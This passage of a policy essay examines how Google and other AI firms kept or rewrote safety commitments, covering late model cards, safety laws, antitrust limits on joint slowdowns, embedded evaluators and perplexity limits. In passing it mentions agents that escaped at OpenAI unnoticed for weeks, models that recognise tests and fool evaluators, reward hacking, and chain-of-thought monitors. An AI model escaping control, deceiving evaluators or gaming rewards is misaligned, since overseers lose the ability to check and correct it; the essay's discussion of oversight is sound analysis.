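Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. A spokesperson told TIME that the company's models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google now named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as three of the private testers, but said that the UK institute had received the model only after March 25. The statement about rigorous checks was therefore accurate but misleading, because most readers would assume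 that the checks came before the release.

In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI accuses Google of violating the spirit of commitment I by publishing its first safety report so late and leaving outside testing out of it. It also accuses Google of explicitly violating commitment VIII by not stating whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked.

Google has a better defence than the one its spokesperson gave. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text requires a firm to publish its report on the day of release, and Google eventually produced the reports it promised. A release-day deadline could even do some harm if testers rushed their work or dropped more important tasks to finish a document. A model may also become dangerous earlier, when the firm deploys it internally, so the day of public release isn't obviously a better time for disclosure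 than any other.

This defence works fairly well against a complaint about dates alone, but it is less convincing as an account of what Google promised. When a company says it will publish a safety report on each model, people naturally expect the report when they can start using the model, since that is when they need it. If Google meant to publish within two months, it could have said so in 2023 or 2024. The fixed timetable the lawmakers requested would also allow a sensible delay, such as 30 days.

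The defence doesn't cover outside testing. Commitment I covers risk assessment *before* deployment, and the UK institute can't contribute to that if it gets the model afterwards. Google can point to the words "as appropriate", which let the firm decide when an outside evaluation is needed. But it is hard to argue that one wasn't appropriate here, since this was by Google's own account the most capable model on the market, and Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini.

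| What Google had promised | What it did | Was the promise kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each significant release (White House) | Short card after 22 days, specific results after 34 | In words, since there was no deadline, but too late for its purpose |
| Assess risks before deployment (Seoul, I) | Ran internal tests before release, by its own account | Probably, though outsiders can't confirm it |
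| Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" (Seoul, I) | Gave the UK institute the model only after release | Not in spirit |
| Explain how governments and others take part (Seoul, VIII) | Didn't answer in April, named testers in August | No, for about five months |

PauseAI's charge about commitment VIII is the strongest. Because the commitment includes the phrase "if at all", Google could have met it by stating that no government had tested the model yet, which would have caused it only some embarrassment. Google's silence when reporters asked is hard to explain by timing, because it knew the answer.

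Other firms had kept the institute waiting before Google did. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that other firms also seemed to have broken their promises, and that his group chose Google because DeepMind is based in London. So the letter is evidence about Google's conduct, but not about how Google compares with its rivals.

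### Google's reports since then

Google did better with its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro. It published the model card on November 18, 2025, the day it released the model. That month it also wrote a separate report on how the model measured up against the Frontier Safety Framework. But it still didn't name the outside testers, and Mowshowitz complained that this meant nobody could check whether the testers were reputable or ask them to confirm the basic facts.

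Google DeepMind also published the model card for Gemini 4 Argon on time. Its *Model cards*, a dated list of the documents, gives October 13, 2026 for Argon's card. Dragan and Popa's post has the same date, and the public got the model at about that time. The earlier preview went to people whose job is to look for flaws, so it was much closer to a real experiment than the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro to every free user.

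A safety report can be long and published on time but still be hard to use. Mowshowitz found Argon's report frustrating because it often gave scores without enough information to interpret them. He also noticed that Google compared Argon with either Gemini 3.8 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on which made Argon look better. According to the model card, Argon's red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which is little help to a reader who doesn't know the thresholds. Even so, a critic can find these faults only because Google published so much, whereas in April 2025 there was almost nothing to examine.

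The record for the later Gemini 4 models is less clear. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Carbon's wider release on November 10. Carbon went to paying users, and in the Gemini app only to subscribers of Google's most expensive plan, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. Neon followed on November 18. In late November, Google DeepMind's list had an entry for Argon but none for Carbon, Neon or the smaller Hydrogen.

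This doesn't prove that Google released three models without cards. It may have published the cards elsewhere, and it did publish some safety results for Neon in its launch announcement. The list may also have been out of date, but it included a new version of another model, Gemini Omni Flash, from November 5, so someone had updated it that month. Google had also given separate cards to much smaller updates, such as Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash.

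Google may think that Argon's report covers the whole model family. It told Fortune in April 2025 that it would release a more complete safety report once per family. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, objected that a version adapted for programming or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original. His objection applies well to Carbon, which turned more software flaws into working attacks than earlier models did. If Google did rely on Argon's report for Carbon, it would have narrowed its promise to report on every significant release so that it covered only the first model in each series.

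### Late and missing reports at other firms

OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. Google took just as long to publish a safety report for a release of its own a month later. OpenAI told TIME that it had tested Deep Research rigorously. In April, it published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

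OpenAI's argument is reasonable under the Seoul text, which covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". But a less capable model can still be dangerous, and a firm could use this argument to avoid reporting on every model it sells except its most capable one. Google, for example, would owe no report on Neon if Carbon were more capable overall.

Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI was slower than either company. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, and TIME reported in late August that it still had not published a safety report. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, so the company may have posted it shortly before TIME's article without much publicity. Either way, the wait was about six weeks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses the later model for weapons, cyberattacks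 and manipulation under the company's newer framework, so xAI has at least begun to report on the main dangers.

The most expensive safety commitment OpenAI may have broken was its promise of computing power for research. In July 2023 the company announced a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing several people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything near the promised share.

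OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep its promise, and it could argue that other teams are doing the work. It could also keep the promise more easily now, since a fifth of the computing power it had in 2023 is a small part of what it has in 2026. But the team needed that power in 2023 and 2024, so providing it later would do little for the people who relied on the promise. Competition is a likely reason for the shortage, because the same chips could train and run products. The reports establish that the team went short, but not who decided this or why.

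### Rewriting a promise

In its best-known retreat from a safety promise, Google withdrew the promise rather than breaking it. In 2018, after employees protested against its work for the Pentagon, Google listed uses of AI it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed the list on February 4, 2025, the day it published the second version of its safety framework. Google therefore had no company pledge against weapons to break by the time of its deal with the US Defense Department. Whether the deal has helped to break Demis Hassabis and Jeff Dean's personal pledge depends on how the military uses Gemini.

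Rewriting a promise damages trust less than breaking it, because employees, customers and governments get notice of the change and can respond, as Alex Turner did when he resigned. They can't respond to a breach kept secret. Some changes also make a framework stricter. Google has published four versions of its framework in 23 months, and the third, in September 2025, added large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour to the dangers Google tests its models for.

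A firm that can change a promise whenever it becomes hard to keep hasn't really limited itself. The promise matters when a model is ready, a rival is ahead and the safeguards aren't finished, because that is when the firm is tempted to break it. So it is important whether a firm rewrites its rules after learning something about the risk or about its competitors.

Anthropic's change in early 2026 belongs mainly in the latter group. Under its original 2023 policy, the company would pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that the revised policy narrowed the conditions for a delay. Anthropic would now delay a model that could cause a catastrophe "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said that commitments by a single company made little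 sense if its competitors were racing ahead.

Under that wording, Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race, such as the one in the autumn of 2026. *Racing to the Precipice* describes close races as the most dangerous kind, so the promise does not apply when outsiders would most want it to.

Kaplan's reason may be sound, and Dario Amodei later used the same reason when he called for a joint slowdown. Anthropic also made the change openly. Max Tegmark, founder of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, still thought Anthropic was the most striking example of labs that "succumb to the incentives", because it had talked so much about safety. He blamed the companies for the race, since they had resisted turning their promises into law for years.

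Whether the change broke the Seoul commitments is arguable. Under Commitment IV, a firm doesn't deploy a model if safeguards can't keep the risk within the limits, and there is no exception for a firm that has lost its lead. But firms may change their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic did explain. A critic can answer that this allows a firm to change only its methods, and that it must still keep risk below its limits. I find that reading more natural, although the text is loose enough to allow the other one.

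### When a rival is less careful

Like Anthropic, Google has made its safeguards depend on its competitors. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, Google's adoption of its own protocols could depend on whether other firms adopted similar ones. In the current version, Google only concedes that some safeguards do little for society unless other firms match them.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger in the world has changed, and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

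The case for these clauses is clearest for theft. Suppose Google spends heavily to stop spies from stealing a model, while a rival leaves an equally capable model poorly guarded. The spies will steal the rival's model, and Google's spending will have protected hardly anyone. A public rule for such cases is also more honest than a strict promise that the firm would secretly abandon under pressure. OpenAI's rule would at least lead to a public warning.

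The argument is weaker for misuse by customers, because a second unguarded model adds to the harm from the first. Suppose a careless rival's model helps 100 criminals a month. Another 30 wouldn't bother to seek out that model, but would use Gemini if it helped them, because it is already on their phones. If Google dropped its safeguards, Gemini would help these 30 as well. This second group could be large because Gemini reaches so many people.

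The firms also have to judge their rivals' safeguards, which they often can't examine properly. A company that wants to release soon has a strong incentive to conclude that a competitor's safeguards are weak. An external evaluator that had tested both companies' models could judge the safeguards better.

OpenAI's requirement to stay above the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards. Suppose, on an invented scale from 0 to 100, that one firm's safeguards fall from 80 to 50. OpenAI and any other firm with the same rule could then go down to 51, but none of them could use the rule to go below 50. The rule would pull everyone close to the least careful firm, but it would not start a cycle of further cuts. Google's sentence of February 2025 had no such minimum. If two firms each made their safeguards depend on the other's without a minimum, a small cut by one could justify a slightly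 larger cut by the other, and so on.

These clauses could also support a joint slowdown if firms promised to tighten their safety commitments when rivals tighten theirs. As written, the clauses mostly allow firms to loosen their commitments.

### Scores for promises and for keeping them

Several groups have tried to measure the firms' conduct. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, uses a detailed guide to score the public record of 16 companies against the eight commitments of 2023. Some of the 16 made the commitments later than the first seven companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a model, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

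Wang and colleagues could score only what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its models. It may have had good reasons not to describe its defences. The method works much better for the promise to publish reports, because disclosure is what the company promised.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed the commitments themselves. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found across all 12 would still score only 52%. A firm can therefore follow its framework perfectly and still fall well short of this standard, so keeping its commitments doesn't prove that it is safe. The standard is demanding, though, and some of its criteria may not suit a technology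 whose worst accidents have never happened.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies in its AI Safety Index, for which a panel of independent experts reviews more than 30 indicators. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, while Google DeepMind received a C and xAI and Meta were in the D range. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so its choice of indicators probably reflects a strict view of the danger.

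The comparisons behind the grades are more informative than the grades themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compares what seven developers disclosed about particular models. On biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's report on Claude 4 Opus was highly detailed and covered at least ten evaluations, including comparisons with human performance and a trial of how much the model helped people acquire a bioweapon. Google's material on Gemini 2.5 Pro was moderately detailed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had published nothing on the subject for its R1 model.

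In the Gemini dispute, Google was late to publish and evasive about its testers, but by July 2025 it had published more about these dangers than some competitors. Public criticism tends to fall on firms that disclose at least something, because when a firm publishes nothing, critics have no dates to compare or missing names to ask about.

### From promises to laws

The firms intended the White House commitments to last until regulations on the same issues took effect, and some of those regulations now have. The White House accord of September 2026 is not a regulation. It is voluntary, and President Trump called it only "morally binding", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

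| Law | Main duties on safety information | In force | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by its release | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, and tell the state about serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
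| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, and give regulators technical documentation | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law sets a deadline, which the voluntary promises lacked. A large developer must publish its report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Google declined to give similar information in April 2025, and it would probably break the law if it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same way today.

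People might still disagree about whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment. Under the law, giving others a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it is not deployment. Argon's two-week preview for security specialists might well qualify for this exception. A release to hundreds of millions of free users almost certainly wouldn't, even if the company collected their feedback.

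California's law also requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, and bars it from making materially false statements about whether it does. But the developer may change the framework at any time, if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore lawfully make the same change again. In this respect the law gives legal force to the approach agreed in Seoul, which lets firms revise their promises as long as they do so publicly.

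The European law is tougher but less visible to the public, because most of the documentation goes to the European Commission's AI Office. Outsiders may learn little unless the company chooses to publish more. Google has until August 2027 to bring Gemini 2.5 Pro into compliance, because it put the model on the market before the duties began.

California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about three minutes of Google's planned infrastructure spending in 2026, so it would hurt Google mainly through bad publicity. But a fine of 3% of Alphabet's turnover would be about $12 billion, based on its 2025 revenue, which is much more than a few weeks of extra testing would cost.

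Enforcement has barely begun. New York's law is not yet in force, and the European Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. The first public dispute under California's law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that this rating triggered extra safeguards to keep the model from acting against its makers' wishes. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous.

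The accusation doesn't seem to have led to a fine, and only California's attorney general can seek one. A court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised before deciding whether the company had broken the law. Companies that want to avoid such cases can write clearer frameworks or vaguer ones, and the state sets few minimum standards for what a framework must contain.

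## Can competitors hold each other to a slower pace?

California and New York make AI companies publish their safety policies, but neither state limits how fast a company may improve its models. A slower pace therefore depends mostly on whether the firms can agree on one and check that everyone keeps to it.

### What rivals may agree on

American antitrust law lets any firm slow down by itself. The trouble starts when competitors agree to do it together, because their customers lose the rivalry that brings them better products. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists the forms that cooperation between AI labs could take, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains how enforcers would probably see many of them. Together they suggest this rough ranking:

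| Agreement between rivals | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks, jailbreaks and accidents | Low | The information is technical and says little about business plans |
| Test models together | Low | Each firm still makes its own decisions |
| Set common safety standards | Medium | Standards can shut out smaller competitors |
| Exchange training plans or release dates | High | Each firm learns its rivals' strategy |
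| Pause together, or limit how capable models may become | Highest | Customers get less than competition would give them |

In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to be an antitrust problem. Warning competitors about a new jailbreak is much the same kind of sharing. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

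Dario Amodei's plan for pacing includes limits on the speed of progress, which belong at the bottom of the table. He therefore asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Officials would not have to take part in the talks.

Sam Altman saw no need to wait because he was describing work a firm can do without anyone's agreement. OpenAI could let in evaluators, improve its monitoring and publish its methods, and The Indian Express reports that he hoped other companies would "learn from our approaches and propose their own". Each man was right about what his own plan required. But in late November Altman proposed that the labs agree on capability limits, so he may now need the exemption he had been willing to do without.

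An agreement between competitors to slow down might violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose members had refused to bid against one another on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court rejected the idea that competition itself could be harmful. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes an expert who thinks this case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

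On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, on behalf of all paying subscribers. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", and that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object if each company slows down independently (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

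The suit looks weak on the facts. Its main evidence of an agreement is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed the essay on the day it appeared, though Musk wrote three words and Hassabis said the details still needed work. The subscribers may also struggle to show that they lost anything, since Google released four Gemini 4 models in the weeks after the alleged slowdown began. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a federal judge recently dismissed consumers' claim that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because they had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search engines. Still, even a weak suit gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against signing anything more specific.

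Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. They are unlikely to get it soon. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off", because the rules could keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. Most of the experts the Chamber consulted also opposed an exemption, though many wanted the agencies to explain what is legal.

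A firm can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a specific plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate implies. But a favourable letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, and most of the joint work that companies have room for is sharing and testing. The safest legal route to a limit on how fast firms move is a law that sets the limit itself, because the firms would then be following a government rule instead of an agreement with each other.

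### What an evaluator on the inside could see

Even a lawful agreement would fail if each firm suspected the others of cheating. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". To address this, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators who could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", according to The Indian Express.

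Such an evaluator could find out when a training run began, how much computing power it used, and whether employees started using a model before the safety tests were finished. They could read incident reports, notice that someone had switched off a monitor to save time, and talk to engineers who disagreed with a decision. Most of this leaves records, so to hide a breach a company would have to falsify the records or withhold them from the evaluator.

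An evaluator would have more trouble detecting a project run on computers they didn't know about. They might also miss a new training method that gets much more capability out of the same chips, since the power bill and the schedule would look normal. Employee-like access also can't reveal what employees don't know. OpenAI's staff overlooked its escaped agents for weeks. A model that recognises a test can also fool an embedded evaluator as easily as anyone else.

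METR's work at Anthropic is the best trial of the idea so far. METR's staff spent 11 weeks there, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Their summary, published in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, describes their access as unprecedented. They saw figures on training and computing power, test results for internal models and forecasts for future ones, and they interviewed Anthropic employees.

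METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected its findings, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. METR warned that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together, so even an evaluator who sees almost everything may not know exactly how fast a company is moving.

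The redactions harm a pacing agreement less than they harm public debate. A rival can do without Anthropic's training secrets as long as someone it trusts confirms that Anthropic has stayed within the limit, and antitrust lawyers would prefer that the rival learn nothing more. If the same evaluator worked inside every firm, each firm could learn whether the others had complied without seeing their plans.

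Quick detection would also reduce the gain from cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm that raced in secret for six months gained a lead worth three months of full-speed work. If an evaluator noticed after one month, the lead would be worth only two weeks. That might be too little to justify breaking the agreement, although some of Google's launches in the autumn were about two weeks apart.

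Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two of the six firms known to have promised this kind of access. Anthropic has gone furthest in practice. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research only a few days of access, though it later promised more. Google took part in METR's earlier study of internal agents, so it lets outsiders look at some of its internal systems, but it doesn't appear to have promised to let in a permanent team. Satya Nadella of Microsoft has welcomed the idea but hasn't promised it.

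Choosing the evaluators could cause disputes too. Hugging Face asked to join Anthropic's programme in September, the same month Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Nvidia sells chips to most of the firms in the race, and its chief executive opposes a joint slowdown. Evaluators may also have to tell the government what they learned. According to AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage*, an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others is to include compelled testimony from METR. This could give evaluators' findings some legal force, but it could also lead companies to show evaluators less.

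### A number to agree on

An evaluator can't check whether progress is "slower than it otherwise could be", Altman's description of pacing in September, because nobody knows how fast a company would otherwise have gone. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs should instead compare their models by perplexity, a number that measures how well a model predicts text.

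During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to guess the next token in a vast collection of text. To measure perplexity, engineers give it text that it hasn't seen and record the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is

log-perplexity = the average of −ln p over all the tokens.

A perfect predictor would score 0. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. On OpenAI's main test, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37% and GPT-4 about 40%.

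These small improvements came with large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, and GPT-4 could reason in writing. A model at about 0.76, equivalent to 47%, began to solve mathematical problems that had been unsolved for years, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

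Pachocki wants the labs to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can monitor AI well enough. Current monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. He gives a successor to these monitors as an example of a milestone the labs would have to reach before setting a new limit and milestone.

On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made this part of a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand it. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted on X that this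 was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

The main advantage of perplexity is that a lab can measure it during pretraining, before the model has become an agent that could break out of a test. A limit on public releases would apply only after that point. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would not account for. An employee of METR, writing in a personal capacity, preferred perplexity to computing power for this reason.

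On December 4 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that a limit on perplexity alone would restrain the wrong models. Labs use reinforcement learning after pretraining to make a model much better at programming, science and working as an agent, but this doesn't change its pretraining score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores among them come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

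| Model | Log-perplexity after pretraining (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Zvi Mowshowitz finds the same problem in OpenAI's graph in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. GPT-5.2 scored about as well as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, despite being far more capable.

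Kaplan also thinks labs would learn to game the number, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards in that stage can teach a model to chase points or cheat. Anthropic's larger recent models also did better than its smaller ones on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better (2.67 for Fable 5.2 and 3.19 for Haiku 5.5). A limit on pretraining could therefore steer labs away from the better-behaved models. Kaplan cautions that this evidence is hard to interpret because models have become better at noticing tests.

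Kaplan's figures are a convincing argument against using perplexity alone, but OpenAI had proposed using it "alongside other evaluations". Kaplan would combine benchmarks run after all training is finished with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. He would also track how much AI speeds up research, let auditors work inside the labs, and make labs wait before they use a new model internally to build its successor. The two companies mainly disagree about how much weight to give perplexity.

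Comparing companies would still be difficult. Labs divide text into tokens differently, so their scores per token aren't comparable. Suppose one model splits a page into 1,000 tokens and scores 0.80, for a total of 800, while another splits it into 800 tokens and scores 0.95, for a total of 760. The second model predicts the page better because its total is lower, even though its score per token is worse. Dividing each total by the number of characters on the page would fix this. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI tests its models on its own private code, so outsiders can't check its figures. An evaluator could instead run every company's model on the same secret text, though a model trained mostly on similar material would still have an advantage.

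More importantly, OpenAI hasn't proposed a first limit, a verifier or a penalty. Amodei's second essay, published hours earlier, was more specific on some of these points. He wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to be able to block training or deployment, and he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. A waiting period is easy to verify, because an evaluator mostly has to check dates. If a company that produced such a model every six months had to wait three months each time, and made no progress on the next one while it waited, it could produce at most four in three years instead of six. In practice its staff would keep working with the older model, so the delay would be shorter. The companies would also have to agree on how to measure whether a model is "much more capable", which is the same measurement problem as before.

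### Companies that stay out

Mark Zuckerberg has rejected a coordinated slowdown, and nobody can make Meta join a voluntary one. This matters less while Meta and xAI are well behind Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. An agreement among those three would cover the most capable models until the others caught up. The three would then have to drop the limit or let Meta pass them, unless a law bound Meta by then.

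In July 2026, employees of AI companies, including some at Meta, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories from July 28, has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. These counts don't show how common the view is at each company, because the signatories chose to take part and Google and Meta are much bigger than Anthropic and OpenAI.

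China is a harder problem, because neither an American law nor an agreement in California would apply there. David Sacks argued in August that an American regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints", Fortune (2026) reported. The first reactions to Amodei's September essay seemed to support Sacks. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

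Relations have improved a little since then. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping in November that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Trump gave no details, and the Chinese account was about keeping AI under human control, not slowing it down. An agreement among American firms could include a clause that ends it if a Chinese model comes within a stated distance of theirs. This would limit what the firms could lose, but it would also let them resume the race when it was closest.

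Investors may object as well. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic called for pacing while it prepared to sell shares to the public, and that xAI raised $20 billion to speed up its work. People who pay for fast growth won't welcome a promise to grow more slowly. But a joint slowdown should worry them less than a solo one, because no firm would lose customers to the others. The planned share sale also hasn't prevented all restraint, since Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI.

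Google's shareholders might gain from a slower race in the short run. If an agreement limited the size or frequency of training runs, Google could rent out more of the chips it now reserves for research. Its investors would be giving up a possible lead in a few years for more revenue now. Many of them might accept that if they knew that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to the same limits.

### What governments have done

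The US government has shown that it can stop a release, but it hasn't set a pace for releases. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" giving officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but explicitly created no licensing requirement. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that on June 10 Amodei said the government should go further and make testing compulsory for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

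Two days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the voluntary framework works like a licence in practice.

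These controls solve some of the problems of a private agreement. Firms can't ignore them, and they raise no antitrust question, because the government makes the decision. But access before release gives officials little influence over how companies use a model internally, and the Hugging Face attack began during internal use. In early November the administration was also refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A firm that doesn't know why officials stopped its rival's model can't easily tell whether they will treat its own the same way.

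The White House accord of September 29 is public but not binding. It asks each company for internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, outside audits, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. AI Central objects that the accord uses "should" throughout and sets no deadlines or penalties. The most useful part for pacing may be the promise to meet regularly to develop safety standards, because the meetings give the firms, including Meta, a place to discuss proposals such as OpenAI's. However, the president's invitation does not exempt the firms from antitrust law.

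France tried to build a broader coalition. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

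### Where Google stands

Since September 2026, Google has accepted outside checks but no limit on its speed. Pichai signed the White House accord, and the company has given the US government early access to its models. If Alphabet follows the accord, an independent committee of its board will oversee the safety controls on Gemini. That would improve on Google's own framework, which names no person or committee with the power to stop a release.

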